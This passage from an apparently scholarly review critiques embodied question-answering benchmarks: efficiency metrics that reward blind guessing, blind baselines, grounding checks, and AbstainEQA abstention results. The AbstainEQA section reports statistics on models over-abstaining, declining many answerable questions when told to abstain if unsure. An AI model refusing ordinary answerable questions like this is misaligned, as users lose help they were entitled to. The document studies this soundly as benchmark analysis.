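Here $c_i$ is the judge's mark for question $i$, converted to the scale from 0 to 100. The path factor $w_i$ is still $\ell_i/\max(p_i,\ell_i)$, but now $p_i$ is the number of steps the agent took and $\ell_i$ is the number of steps in a reference path that is sufficient for answering the question. The reference path is the scripted tour that the question writers watched. It is not the shortest path to the evidence, because the script set its end points without regard to any question. An agent cannot score above 100%, since $\max(p_i,\ell_i)$ is never smaller than $\ell_i$, although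 Majumdar and colleagues say that an agent could do so in theory by taking a shorter path than the reference. If the tour took 200 steps and the answer was visible after 20, an agent that stops at 20 gets the same credit as one that stops at 200.

The more serious problem comes from the substitution. In SPL, success means being at the goal. In OpenEQA's version, success means saying the right words, and an agent can do that from anywhere. Majumdar and colleagues mention that GPT-4, asked for the colour of a staircase railing it has not seen, answers "brown", which is often right. Suppose that it is right in this house and that the tour took 200 steps:

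| What the agent does | Steps | Answer | Correctness | Path factor | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the stairs, looks at the railing and misjudges the colour | 200 | "black" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Searches most of the house and finds the railing | 800 | "brown" | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Stays where it is and guesses | 0 | "brown" | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The agent in the first row explored perfectly but scores zero on both measures. The guesser gets full marks on both, because $p_i = 0$ and so $\ell_i/\max(0,\ell_i) = 1$.

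The same arithmetic applies to the published results. GPT-4 without images scored 35.5 for correctness on the active questions. It took no steps, so its path factor is 1 on every question and the formula gives it an efficiency score of 35.5 as well. GPT-4V, which explored the homes, scored higher for correctness (41.8) but only 7.5 for efficiency. Majumdar and colleagues left GPT-4's efficiency score blank in their table, and they probably did not think of the score as applying to an agent that cannot move. But the formula does not exclude such an agent, or one that can move but has learned not to explore.

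A blind agent with correctness $g$ outscores an exploring agent with correctness $a$ and average path factor $f$ whenever $g > af$, if the factor is about the same on questions the explorer gets right and wrong. GPT-4V's two scores imply a factor of about 0.18, which would correspond to walks five or six times as long as the tours. An explorer that answered as well as OpenEQA's human participants (85.1) would still score below the blind model if it took more than about 2.4 times as many steps as the tour.

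Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) partly fixed this in *3D-Mem*, which describes an agent that stores selected snapshots of a building as its memory. They marked the efficiency of blind models as "N/A". When one of their exploring agents failed to produce an answer, they had GPT-4o guess without images and set the efficiency for that question to zero. On their 184 questions, GPT-4o without images scored 35.9 for correctness, which would also be its efficiency score under the original formula. Of the three agents they tested with question-driven exploration, two had lower efficiency scores (23.4 and 33.3), while 3D-Mem scored 42.0.

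Their rule applies only to declared guesses, so an agent that looks around briefly, sees nothing useful and answers "brown" anyway keeps its credit. *Prune-Then-Plan* uses a stricter rule based on EXPRESS-Bench's consistency metric, and sets efficiency to zero when the agent's images do not support its answer. Zhai and colleagues do not use a reference path. They divide the number of steps by an allowance that grows with the square root of the scene's size, and report the result separately from accuracy. An agent that guessed without looking would still appear quick on this measure, but readers could see its accuracy alongside.

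Efficiency scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *ReEXplore* (2025) and *HIMM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describe the path term as a comparison with the shortest possible path, but OpenEQA's reference is the tour. Both papers list 3D-Mem with GPT-4o at 54.4 for correctness and 33.3 for efficiency, while Yang and colleagues themselves report 52.6 and 42.0 on the 184-question subset, and 53.3 and 38.0 on all 557 questions.

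HIMM's agent scored 65.6 and 48.7. Its lead over 3D-Mem in efficiency is 15.4 or 6.7 points, depending on which paper's score for 3D-Mem is used. A lead of a few points in efficiency between agents from different papers is not good evidence that one explores better.

### Guessing in place of "I don't know"

LLM-Match gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model that often declined could score below a blind model that guessed and was sometimes right. Majumdar and colleagues changed the prompt to try to make the exploring models guess, but this failed, so they replaced declined answers with a blind model's answers. A language model identifies which answers count as declining.

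GPT-4 working from text descriptions of the recordings declined between 36% and 55% of the time, depending on the kind of description. The rule therefore accounts for much of what these agents scored. The effect on the active questions was as follows:

| Agent | Score with substituted guesses | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 38.1 | 23.7 |
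| GPT-4 with a list of objects (ConceptGraphs) | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4 without any images | 35.5 | – |

Almost two thirds of the ConceptGraphs agent's score came from a model that had seen nothing.

A reasonable argument for the rule is that it compares all agents on the same terms, so a cautious model is not at a disadvantage to a rash one. The drawback is that OpenEQA cannot distinguish an agent that can detect when it has not found the answer from one that can't. This difference is important for a household robot, because someone who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet would rather hear "I haven't looked" than a confident "dry".

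### AbstainEQA

That example comes from *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR. The paper introduces AbstainEQA, which tests whether EQA agents decline to answer when they should.

In one survey, fifty non-experts watched videos of homes and other indoor spaces and wrote 500 questions. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the video. A question counted as unanswerable if neither could answer it, and a third annotator reviewed the cases where they disagreed. By this test, an agent should abstain on 32.4% of the questions. People asking a robot about their own home might be vaguer or more precise, so the figure is only a rough guide.

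The researchers sorted the reasons for abstaining into five types:

- *Actionability limitation*: answering would take a physical action, such as opening a box to see what is inside.
- *Referential underspecification*: the question is about "the white cabinet" and there are several.
- *Preference dependence*: the answer is a matter of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful.
- *Information unavailability*: the images can't settle the matter, such as who put the vase on the table.
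- *False presupposition*: the question assumes something untrue, such as a teddy bear on a bed that has none.

Some of these depend on the agent. The agents in IQA could open a fridge, so a question about its contents was fair. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also class the area of a bedroom as unavailable information, though an agent could estimate it from the depth readings in OpenEQA's recordings. In active EQA, an agent that hasn't visited the bathroom should go there before abstaining.

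Annotators wrote 1,636 unanswerable questions to pair with OpenEQA's 1,636 answerable ones. They also marked the images that contain the answer or show why there is none. A language model then paraphrased every question five ways, for a total of 16,360 items. GPT-4o scores the answers with LLM-Match and decides whether each response is an abstention, which excludes hedged answers such as "most likely red". GPT-4o agreed with human labels on abstention in 92% of cases, but it caught only 85% of the abstentions that people identified, so the results may understate how often models decline to answer.

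The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the agent declines. These are the results for three of the models, all from 2025, and for people:

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | 2.6% | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Actionability limitation | 1.2% | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| False presupposition | 0.9% | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
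| Preference dependence | 0.3% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| Referential underspecification | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| All | 1.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini's 42.8% was the best result of any model. When several objects fitted the description, the models almost always picked one and answered.

This table mostly shows what models do by default. The supplement reports another run in which the researchers told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Claude's recall rose from 1.0% to 86.5%, and one instruction cannot have improved its perception that much. Judging how well a model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions also requires knowing how often it declines the answerable ones. The third column below gives this rate, derived from the reported precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) and the equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable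 questions.

| Told to abstain if unsure | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Right decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 19.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 11.1% | 79.3% |
| People | 92.0% | 5.5% | 93.2% |

An agent that abstained on every question would make the right decision half the time. Claude did somewhat better than that, and GPT-5 and Gemini did much better, but all three fell well short of humans. The models also had to give a reason for abstaining, which human checkers judged correct in 82.7% of GPT-5's abstentions, 78.1% of Gemini's and 67.1% of Claude's.

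*Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* tests models that plan actions for robots, and it shows a similar jump. The best model abstained on only 39.0% of 6,069 instructions that it should not have carried out. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 16.5% of them, and a preview version of it abstained on 93.6% with better prompting. High rates are reassuring only if the prompt does not also make the robot refuse sensible requests.

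Other changes helped the models in AbstainEQA less. Letting Qwen3-VL-32B reason at length before it answered lowered its recall from 31.3% to 21.7%. With detailed instructions about when to abstain, Explore-EQA, the agent published with HM-EQA, declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions. But it also declined nearly all the answerable ones, so its decisions were right 49.7% of the time.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested how unanswerable questions affect exploration. They gave the 3D-Mem agent answerable and unanswerable questions about the same target objects, so that the ideal route did not change. The agent reached the target or a suitable viewpoint in 77.2% of episodes when the question was answerable and 61.4% when it was not. The average number of images it processed rose from 35.9 to 51.4. Its average path length rose only from 7.8 to 8.3, because some paths became longer and others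 shorter.

The supplement breaks down 100 successful episodes by type, with percentages that convert to the following counts. In 27 episodes, the question called for missing information or a physical action, and the agent walked farther than before in 20 of them, apparently looking for evidence it could not get. In 55 episodes, the question was vague or a matter of taste, and the agent shortened its path in 28 and lengthened it in 16. The researchers also report an effect size of −1.000 for the difference in path length. That would mean every path in one group was longer than every path in the other, which is impossible if, as they say, 16 of the 100 paths did not change.

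A weakness of AbstainEQA is that models can score well on it without seeing the images. Fine-tuning, or further training, on AbstainEQA examples raised a small model's share of right decisions from 59.6% to 86.5%. When the researchers repeated the training of this model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 85.9% with randomly chosen images and 86.5% with no images. A simple classifier that uses only the words in the question also reached 85.9%. That is higher than GPT-5's score with the images, though GPT-5 was tested on a different selection of questions.

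An agent can guess from a question's wording whether it is answerable. Questions that start with "who" are usually unanswerable in this dataset, whatever the room looks like. Wu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose datasets in which the same question is answerable in one building and not in another. For example, "What does the painting on the wall depict?" is answerable in a room with one painting but ambiguous in a room with three, so an agent has to look at the room to tell.

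## How many questions can be answered without looking?

The classifier that did well on AbstainEQA from wording alone is a blind baseline, a model that answers questions without seeing any images. Researchers use blind baselines to measure how well a model can score on a benchmark without gathering evidence. If a blind model and an agent that walked through the house each answer half the questions correctly, the agent's score is no evidence that the walk helped.

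Even if a blind model scores as well as the agent, the agent's walk may still have been useful. The two could each get 50 of 100 questions right with no correct answers in common, and when both say that a sofa is grey, the agent may have seen it while the blind model only guessed. A low blind score doesn't prove that the questions require looking, because another blind model may guess better.

### The blindfold study

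Anand and colleagues ran the test on the enlarged EQA v1 in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*. Three of their question-only models were very simple:

- The majority model always gives the most common answer in the dataset.
- The nearest-neighbour model looks up the same question in the training set and gives its most common answer there. If the question is missing, it uses the training question that shares the most words.
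- The bag-of-words model turns each of a question's $n$ words into a list of 100 numbers $x_i$ and averages them, $h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$, which discards the word order. A linear classifier then turns $h$ into a probability for each answer.

The table compares the blind models' accuracy with that of the two published agents, PACMAN and its successor, which broke a question into subgoals. The starting distance doesn't affect the blind models because they never move.

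| Model | 10 actions from target | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, imitation only | 48.48% | 40.59% | 39.87% |
| PACMAN, then reinforcement | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| Subgoal agent, imitation only | 43.14% | 41.96% | 38.74% |
| Subgoal agent, then reinforcement | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |
| Majority | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
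| Bag of words | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |

Only the subgoal agent trained with reinforcement learning beat the bag-of-words model, and only from the nearest starting point. From there, the bag-of-words model answered one more question correctly than PACMAN. From 50 actions away, it led PACMAN by almost ten percentage points, or about 90 of the 933 test questions.

The lookup worked because, although the test homes were new, all but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set. Many questions had also passed the entropy filter even though one answer to each was right about half the time. For example, half of the bathtubs were grey.

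In one run, the bag-of-words model correctly answered 53.31% of colour questions and 51.72% of room questions, but only 9.09% of questions about what is on or next to something. Anand and colleagues point out that this last type was rare in training and had more varied answers.

They conclude that visual input was harming the agents. That fits how the agents were trained. PACMAN's answering network trained on images from the shortest path, but in the test it got images from wherever the navigator had stopped, which could be the wrong room. A network trained on close-ups of the target would probably do better with no image than with an image of something else.

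When Anand and colleagues gave the answering network images from the shortest path, its accuracy was 55.9%, and a version with the bag-of-words question encoder reached 56.5%. With the networks of 2018, perfect navigation raised accuracy only about six points above guessing without images, so answer accuracy on EQA v1 could hardly have shown whether an agent was good at finding things.

### Removing one input at a time

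A model can also exploit a dataset by looking at the images and ignoring the question. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested both this shortcut and answering from the question alone. They retrained each published model with either its images or its question replaced by zeros and nothing else changed. The EQA v1 model got images from the shortest path, and the IQA model got a complete map of the objects in the kitchen. The models were tested in homes and kitchens they had not seen before.

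| What the answering model received | EQA v1 | IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question and visual input | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Visual input only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Neither (most common answer) | 19.8% | 41.7% |

Balancing the answers in IQA worked, and the question and the images were each almost useless alone. On EQA v1, either one alone gave more than twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

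The model that scored 44.2% from images alone didn't know the question, but the shortest path ends at the target, so the images show which object the question is about. More than half of the questions ask for a colour, and naming the most prominent colour in view would often give the right answer.

The full model's 64.0% is well above the 55.9% that Anand and colleagues got from nearly the same set-up. Estimates of how much the images improved accuracy therefore range from about six to 15 percentage points.

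Thomason and colleagues also tested PACMAN's navigator without the question. Starting 30 actions from the target, it ended 4.11 metres away without the question and 4.17 metres away with it. Starting 50 actions from the target, it ended 8.83 metres away in both cases. Knowing the question made no real difference to how close the first EQA agent got to the target, even though it was supposed to explore in search of an answer. The researchers recommend that every paper report both controls, one without images and one without language.

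### Reading navigation beside answers

Wu and colleagues accepted the blindfold result but objected to judging agents by answers alone. They proposed measuring grounding, meaning whether the answer rests on what the agent observed, by the agent's progress towards the target. The blind model fails by this measure because they assign it the progress of a random walker, which ended 0.44 metres farther from the target when it began at the farthest start. Their own agent, a simple network trained without reinforcement learning, started 11.01 metres away and ended 2.36 metres closer. It answered 47.29% of the questions correctly, three percentage points lower than the bag-of-words model.

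They also suggested an easier test, the calibration setting. Before the real questions, a user adds up to five objects to the new home, such as a mailbox, a tripod or a safe, and asks the agent what colour each one is. Because the user already knows the answers, the agent can use them to adjust its navigation to this home, while a second training signal keeps it from forgetting what it learned in other homes. After calibration, the agent ended 3.39 metres closer to the target from the farthest start and answered 48.83% of questions correctly.

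Wu and colleagues say that calibration needs no extra supervision. But the navigator learns by copying the shortest path to each object, which still requires a known route, either from a search algorithm in the simulator or from a user who marks it.

Wu and colleagues are right that a blind model cannot pass a test that also scores movement. However, their evidence doesn't show that the moving agents answered from what they saw. Progress and accuracy are averaged separately, so an agent could get closer in some episodes and guess correctly in others. Wu and colleagues also show PACMAN giving a right answer from far away. Calibration brought the agent a metre closer on average, but the agent gave only about 14 more correct answers out of 933 and still scored below the bag-of-words model.

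### Blind scores on newer benchmarks

Templates were only part of the problem. People wrote OpenEQA's questions, yet GPT-4 without images scored 35.5 on the active form, about the same as the two GPT-4 agents that Majumdar and colleagues gave lists of detected objects (34.4 and 34.2). Giving the weaker LLaMA-2 one of the two kinds of list lowered its score from 29.0 to 23.9. When the agent declined to answer, the blind model's guess was used instead, so the whole loss came from questions that the agent did answer, where the list led it to worse answers.

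Blind scores vary greatly by type of question. The scores below, from *ReEXplore*, are for GPT-4o without images, GPT-4V after exploring, and people who watched the tour. *ReEXplore* lists the GPT-4o scores among agents that read captions, but Yang and colleagues give the same total, 35.9, for the blind model.

| Type of question | GPT-4o, blind | GPT-4V, after exploring | People |
|---|---|---|---|
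| Functional reasoning | 61.8 | 45.6 | 78.9 |
| Object state | 50.9 | 51.9 | 97.8 |
| Spatial reasoning | 40.8 | 39.5 | 84.8 |
| World knowledge | 38.4 | 36.6 | 88.5 |
| Object attributes | 27.3 | 51.5 | 85.4 |
| Object localisation | 25.0 | 34.3 | 72.8 |
| Object recognition | 22.0 | 34.0 | 89.7 |

Both models answered only 184 questions, about 26 of each type, so gaps of ten points may be chance. The overall pattern still makes sense, since images helped most with colours and other attributes, which vary from home to home. They did not help with functional questions such as how to cool down a room, where "open a window" is a sensible answer almost anywhere.

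EXPRESS-Bench questions look even easier to guess. In *Beyond the Destination*, three language models scored between 57.25 and 59.15 without images, and GPT-4o-mini scored 58.37 with images picked at random from the recorded path. The researchers note that the questions usually concern the last image on the path, which a random selection can easily miss. The scale also inflates the scores, because EXPRESS-Bench divides the judge's mark of 1 to 5 by 5, so a completely wrong answer earns 20 points. On OpenEQA's scale, 59.15 would be about 49.

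Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient EQA*, removed the answer options from 100 HM-EQA questions and had a language model mark the answers. GPT-4o without images scored 29.5, Explore-EQA 39.0 and their own agent 54.25. These scores can't be compared with results on the original multiple-choice questions, such as the 77.6% that *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports.

One way to compare agents across benchmarks that have a human score is to measure how much of the gap between blind guessing and human performance each agent closes. This fraction does not depend on the benchmark's scoring scale.

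| Benchmark and agent | Blind model | Agent | People | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEQA, GPT-4V (2024) | 35.5 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 13% |
| OpenEQA, the HIMM agent of Li and colleagues (2026) | 35.9 | 65.6 | 85.1 | 60% |
| EXPRESS-Bench, the agent in *Beyond the Destination* (2025) | 59.15 | 63.95 | 83.99 | 19% |
| EXPRESS-Bench, *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) | 59.15 | 78.81 | 83.99 | 79% |

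Agents now score clearly above the blind models. The HIMM comparison is fairly well controlled because the agent and the blind model both use GPT-4o. *EmbodiedBrain* uses a newer model than the blind DeepSeek-V3 it is compared with, and a newer model might also guess better. That effect is probably small, since blind GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than blind GPT-4 on OpenEQA, and blind DeepSeek-V3 beat the far smaller LLaMA-3-8b by less than two points on EXPRESS-Bench.

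A blind model can still keep up with a moving agent, as in the 2026 audit by Garg and colleagues.

### Faulty datasets and predictable homes

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the blind scores on OpenEQA to "a large degree of regularity in the world". Most refrigerators are in kitchens, for example, and a household robot should know that. But some regularities come from the dataset. Half the bathtubs in EQA v1 are grey, and the colours in its homes partly reflect the stock of 3D models they share. A robot that learned these colour patterns would have false expectations in a real house.

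Probability theory gives a simple account of what an agent should do with such expectations. After the question $q$ and observations $o$, its belief in an answer $a$ should follow

$$P(a \mid q, o) \propto P(o \mid a, q)\, P(a \mid q)$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the answer before the agent has looked, and a blind model can use nothing else. A competent agent uses the prior to choose where to look first and abandons it if the camera shows otherwise. A dataset is flawed when its $P(a \mid q)$ differs from that of the homes it is meant to represent.

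One way to separate common sense from patterns in the dataset is to ask people to guess. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) tested people on questions about photographs they had not seen. They got 7.9% right, while a model trained only on the questions and answers got 17.2%. The best model with access to the images got 19.4%. The researchers found many of the blind model's answers plausible and close to common sense. But its nine-point lead over people probably came largely from patterns they had no chance to learn, such as which answers the dataset's writers favoured.

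The blind scores on EQA v1 and OpenEQA measure different things. The bag-of-words model was trained on 7,190 of EQA v1's own questions and answers. GPT-4 had no such training on OpenEQA, so its score of 35.5 mostly reflects general knowledge, along with lucky guesses on yes/no questions and half marks from the judge.

Repeated runs can separate lucky guesses from answers based on expectation, because a model with a firm expectation about fridges would give the same answer every time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on its 522 tasks without the images or video. The model scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when it had them. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, so nearly all its successes were luck.

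One way to prevent guessing is to balance the answers, as IQA did. Knowing what homes are usually like then can't help an agent choose an answer, but the test also can't measure whether the agent would use that knowledge sensibly in a real home.

Benchmark designers can also filter out the questions that a blind model gets right. For *OVO-S-Bench*, a test of spatial understanding from first-person video, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a text-only model to flag questions that could be answered without the video, including from typical room layouts, and had people revise them. GPT-5.4 without the video then scored 37.1%, close to the 31.3% expected from random guessing, while the best model with the video scored 59.2%. Some shortcuts remained in the route planning questions, where the text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 54.5% with the video.

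A blind score near chance also depends on which model is guessing. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) cites a blind score of 23.8%, where chance is 25%, as evidence that its questions reveal very little about their answers. But the model was Qwen3-8B, which is small and was not trained on the dataset. A classifier trained on the questions might have found patterns that Qwen3-8B missed.

Filtering can also make an agent with sound expectations look worse than it is. It removes questions whose obvious answer is correct, so the remaining ones contain more surprises than a real home would. A designer could instead keep every question and report accuracy separately on those that a blind model gets wrong in several runs. This would preserve the natural mix of questions, and guessing would help an agent little on that subset.

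## Does a correct answer show that the agent saw the evidence?

A blind baseline can't show whether an agent guessed that the sofa in a particular house is grey. To find out, an experimenter has to compare the answer with what the agent saw. Two groups of researchers have tried this. In EXPRESS-Bench, a model inspects the agent's last view, and an answer that the view doesn't support loses its marks. Garg and colleagues asked the same questions while varying how much evidence the answering model received.

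### Questions written from the end of a path

*Beyond the Destination* sets its EXPRESS-Bench questions in HM3D's scanned homes. The researchers picked two random points on the same floor of a home, computed the shortest series of moves and turns between them, and kept paths of 10 to 100 actions. They gave the image from the end of each path to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to write questions that the home's owner might ask a robot, such as whether the living room light is still on. The 777 paths yielded 2,044 questions, since one image could lead to several. The average path is 39.8 actions and 6.6 metres long.

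A question written from one picture can be ambiguous in a house with three bedrooms. Reviewers therefore checked the EXPRESS-Bench questions using a video of each path and a plan of each floor. They kept a question only if the home had no other room of the same type, or if the target room was the nearest one to the start. By the researchers' own count, 9.7% of EXPRESS-Bench questions are ambiguous, compared with 35.6% in HM-EQA and 62.3% in OpenEQA. But two people had checked every OpenEQA question and discarded the ambiguous ones, so the EXPRESS-Bench and OpenEQA teams probably defined "ambiguous" differently.

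### Multiplying correctness by grounding

OpenEQA's judge compares the agent's answer with a human one and sees no images. The EXPRESS-Bench judge is a VLM that also sees the agent's final image, and it gives two grades. The correctness grade $\sigma_i$ runs from 1 to 5, as in LLM-Match. The grounding grade $\delta_i$ is 1 if the image shows the object in question and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the image shows the object but the answer gets it wrong, and 0 if the object isn't there. The overall score multiplies them:

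$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i}\delta_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{5}$$

The researchers call this method Exploration-Answer Consistency. They also report $C^*$, which leaves out the grounding grade, and an efficiency score that multiplies each term by OpenEQA's path factor. These are three of the examples from *Beyond the Destination*, with the marks converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Case | Question and correct answer | Agent's answer | Correctness × grounding | Mark |
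|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the right place | Are the kitchen cabinets white? Yes. | Yes | 5 × 1 | 100 |
| Lucky guess | Is the artwork on the living room wall colourful? Yes. | Yes | 5 × 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer from the right place | Is there a lamp on the table near the living room wall? No. | Yes | 1 × 0.5 | 10 |

OpenEQA's judge would give the first two answers full marks. The new metric gives the lucky guess no credit, as the researchers intended.

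The result is less satisfactory in the third case, where the agent went to the right part of the house but misread what it saw. It gets 10 marks out of 100, while an agent that never left the hallway and answered wrongly gets 0. A low $C$ therefore doesn't show whether an agent searches badly or reads images badly. The average grounding grade would help to separate the two, but the researchers report only the combined scores.

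A nearly correct answer can also lose marks twice. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that calls a light beige sofa white gets 4 out of 5. If the judge also decides that "white" is an inaccurate description, the grounding grade falls to 0.5, which cuts the mark from 80 to 40.

### Fine-EQA, and how the scores change

The researchers built an agent called Fine-EQA to go with the benchmark. It works as follows:

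1. GPT-4 reads the question and ranks the types of room that are likely to matter.
2. As the agent moves, it builds a map of explored and occupied space from its depth camera. A VLM rates how promising different spots in the current view are, and these ratings go onto the map.
3. At first the agent heads for frontiers. It chooses among them at random, but with higher probability for those that are promising, near, and next to a lot of unexplored space.
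4. When the VLM recognises a room that ranks highly, the agent searches inside that room, looking in four directions at each stop. After three moves in a row there, it goes back to the frontiers or tries another room.
5. At each step, GPT-4o-mini sees the current image and the question and says whether the image is enough for an answer. When it says yes, or when the agent reaches its limit, GPT-4o-mini answers from the last image.

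The table below compares Fine-EQA with three simpler agents. It also includes a later experiment from *EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which ran four systems on the same questions with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper's own agent, also called EviSeek, lists what it needs to see before it starts to move.

| Agent | Answering model | Ignoring grounding ($C^*$) | With grounding ($C$) | Final distance from target |
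|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | GPT-4o-mini | 62.75 | 36.95 | 7.26 m |
| Frontier exploration | GPT-4o-mini | 60.24 | 38.60 | 6.64 m |
| Random until it finds a relevant room | GPT-4o-mini | 63.34 | 38.54 | 6.46 m |
| Fine-EQA | GPT-4o-mini | 63.95 | 40.55 | 6.43 m |
| No images | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.79 | – | – |
| One model that moves and answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.09 | 19.48 | 6.42 m |
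| EviSeek | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.09 | 41.60 | 6.37 m |
| Fine-EQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.10 | 49.92 | 5.60 m |

Every agent scores more than 17 points lower under $C$, which counts grounding, than under $C^*$, which doesn't. Part of the drop comes from the scoring scales, because a completely wrong answer earns 20 points under $C^*$ and can earn 0 under $C$. Another part arises because *Beyond the Destination* told the answering model to make an appropriate guess when the image wasn't sufficient, and those guesses then lost marks under $C$.

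Counting grounding also changes the ranking of the agents. Random exploration beats frontier exploration by 2.5 points when grounding is ignored, but comes last when it is counted. The effect is larger in the later experiment. Replacing the models inside Fine-EQA with Gemini raised its score for answers alone ($C^*$) by only three points, but its score with grounding ($C$) by nine. The new version was looking at something relevant much more often when it answered, and most of that improvement doesn't show up in $C^*$.

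The agent that used one model for everything scored 13.7 points lower than the same model did without images. An agent that ends up in the wrong room may report what it sees there or say that the object is missing, while a model without images would make a sensible guess.

The distances in the table are surprising. The average path to a target is 6.6 metres, and the original Fine-EQA stopped 6.43 metres from its target on average, so it finished only slightly nearer than it started. A few long detours could raise that average, and an agent can see across a large room. But Fine-EQA kept 63% of its marks after the grounding check, which is a lot for an agent that typically stopped so far from where the question was written. EviSeek scored more than twice as much as the one-model agent with grounding, although it stopped only five centimetres nearer to the target.

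Fine-EQA's results on other datasets are mixed. On the active questions in OpenEQA, it was about as correct as the first GPT-4V agent (43.27 against 41.8) but much more efficient (29.16 against 7.5). On HM-EQA, it answered 56.0% of questions correctly after travelling an average of 54 metres, while Explore-EQA answered 50.4% after 94 metres. Its gains therefore come mostly from stopping sooner. On EXPRESS-Bench, removing frontier exploration lowered $C$ by two points, and removing the search within rooms lowered it by one. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model, lowered $C$ by less than a point and raised efficiency from 16.22 to 20.86.

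### Weaknesses of the grounding check

The judge is given only the last image. That suits questions that a model wrote from one image, but an agent that noticed the right clock, walked on and remembered the time would get a grounding grade of 0. An agent that compared a table in one room with a sink in another could never show both in its final view. *Prune-Then-Plan* points out that the metric also leaves out how the agent behaves from step to step.

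The grounding check also causes a problem when the correct answer is that an object is absent. The judge's instructions call for a grounding grade of 0 when the object in the question doesn't appear in the image. Taken literally, this rule gives no marks to an agent that searched a whole bedroom for a mirror and correctly said there wasn't one. The judge evidently doesn't always follow the rule, since it gave 0.5 in the lamp example, where there was no lamp. Fine-EQA did relatively badly on questions about whether something exists after the grounding check, and this rule may be one reason.

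The judge also has no information about the agent's location. It checks whether a lamp is in the picture and whether the answer describes it correctly. Many bedrooms have a lamp on a nightstand, so an agent in the wrong bedroom could say "on the nightstand" and get full marks for both correctness and grounding. This would help explain why agents that stop so far from the target keep so many of their marks.

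The grounding grades also depend on the judge's accuracy. Majumdar and colleagues compared GPT-4's grades with people's before relying on them, but *Beyond the Destination* reports no such comparison for grounding grades. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, decided when Fine-EQA should stop, answered for it and served as the official judge, so if it tends to misidentify an object, it could make the same mistake at every stage. People screened the questions, which reduces this risk, but nobody screened the grades.

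Scores from different judges are also hard to compare. *EmbodiedBrain* reports a $C^*$ score of 78.81, judged by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same model that its agent ran on. The paper doesn't report $C$, but its efficiency score, which includes grounding, is 40.27. The path factor can't exceed 1, so $C$ must be at least 40.27, but it could be as high as 78.81.

Li and colleagues improved on the method when they tested agents on ESI-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent may have to move objects as well as look at them. They gave their judge, GPT-5.5, every image the answering model had used but not its answer, so that confident wording couldn't influence the grade. The judge graded the images 1 if they settled the question, 0.5 if they were relevant but left it open, and 0 if the evidence was missing. A plain agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.7% of 3,436 questions correctly.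 Weighting each correct answer by its evidence grade reduced this to 43.2%. Li and colleagues caution that the 12.5-point difference isn't all due to guessing, because the agents also received text feedback that the judge wasn't given, such as whether a stack of objects had stayed up.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would only establish that the evidence was in view. An agent can stand in front of a white cabinet and answer "white" because most kitchen cabinets are white. To learn whether the image affected the answer, an experimenter has to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

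### The same questions with different evidence

Garg and colleagues did something close to this. Their agent starts in a computer-generated house and has to find an object, such as a sink. It gets questions about other things, for example which room held the kettle, only after it stops. In the usual active EQA, by contrast, the agent knows the question while it explores.

The correct answers come from a reference route that a planner found from the starting point to the target. The simulator logged which objects were visible along the way. At up to six points on the route, a program used the log to write multiple-choice questions with two to four options. It stored with each question the images that were supposed to support the answer. The test set has 800 questions in 200 episodes, divided equally among routes through one, two, three, and four or more rooms. Random guessing would get 33.0%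 right.

The researchers asked these questions under several conditions. All the scores below come from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with four billion parameters.

| What the answering model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The answer options alone, without the question | 39.0% |
| The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Images from the agent's own run (closed loop) | 45.5% |
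| The stored images that support each question | 58.5% |
| The same images from a new run along the reference route (oracle replay) | 57.4% |

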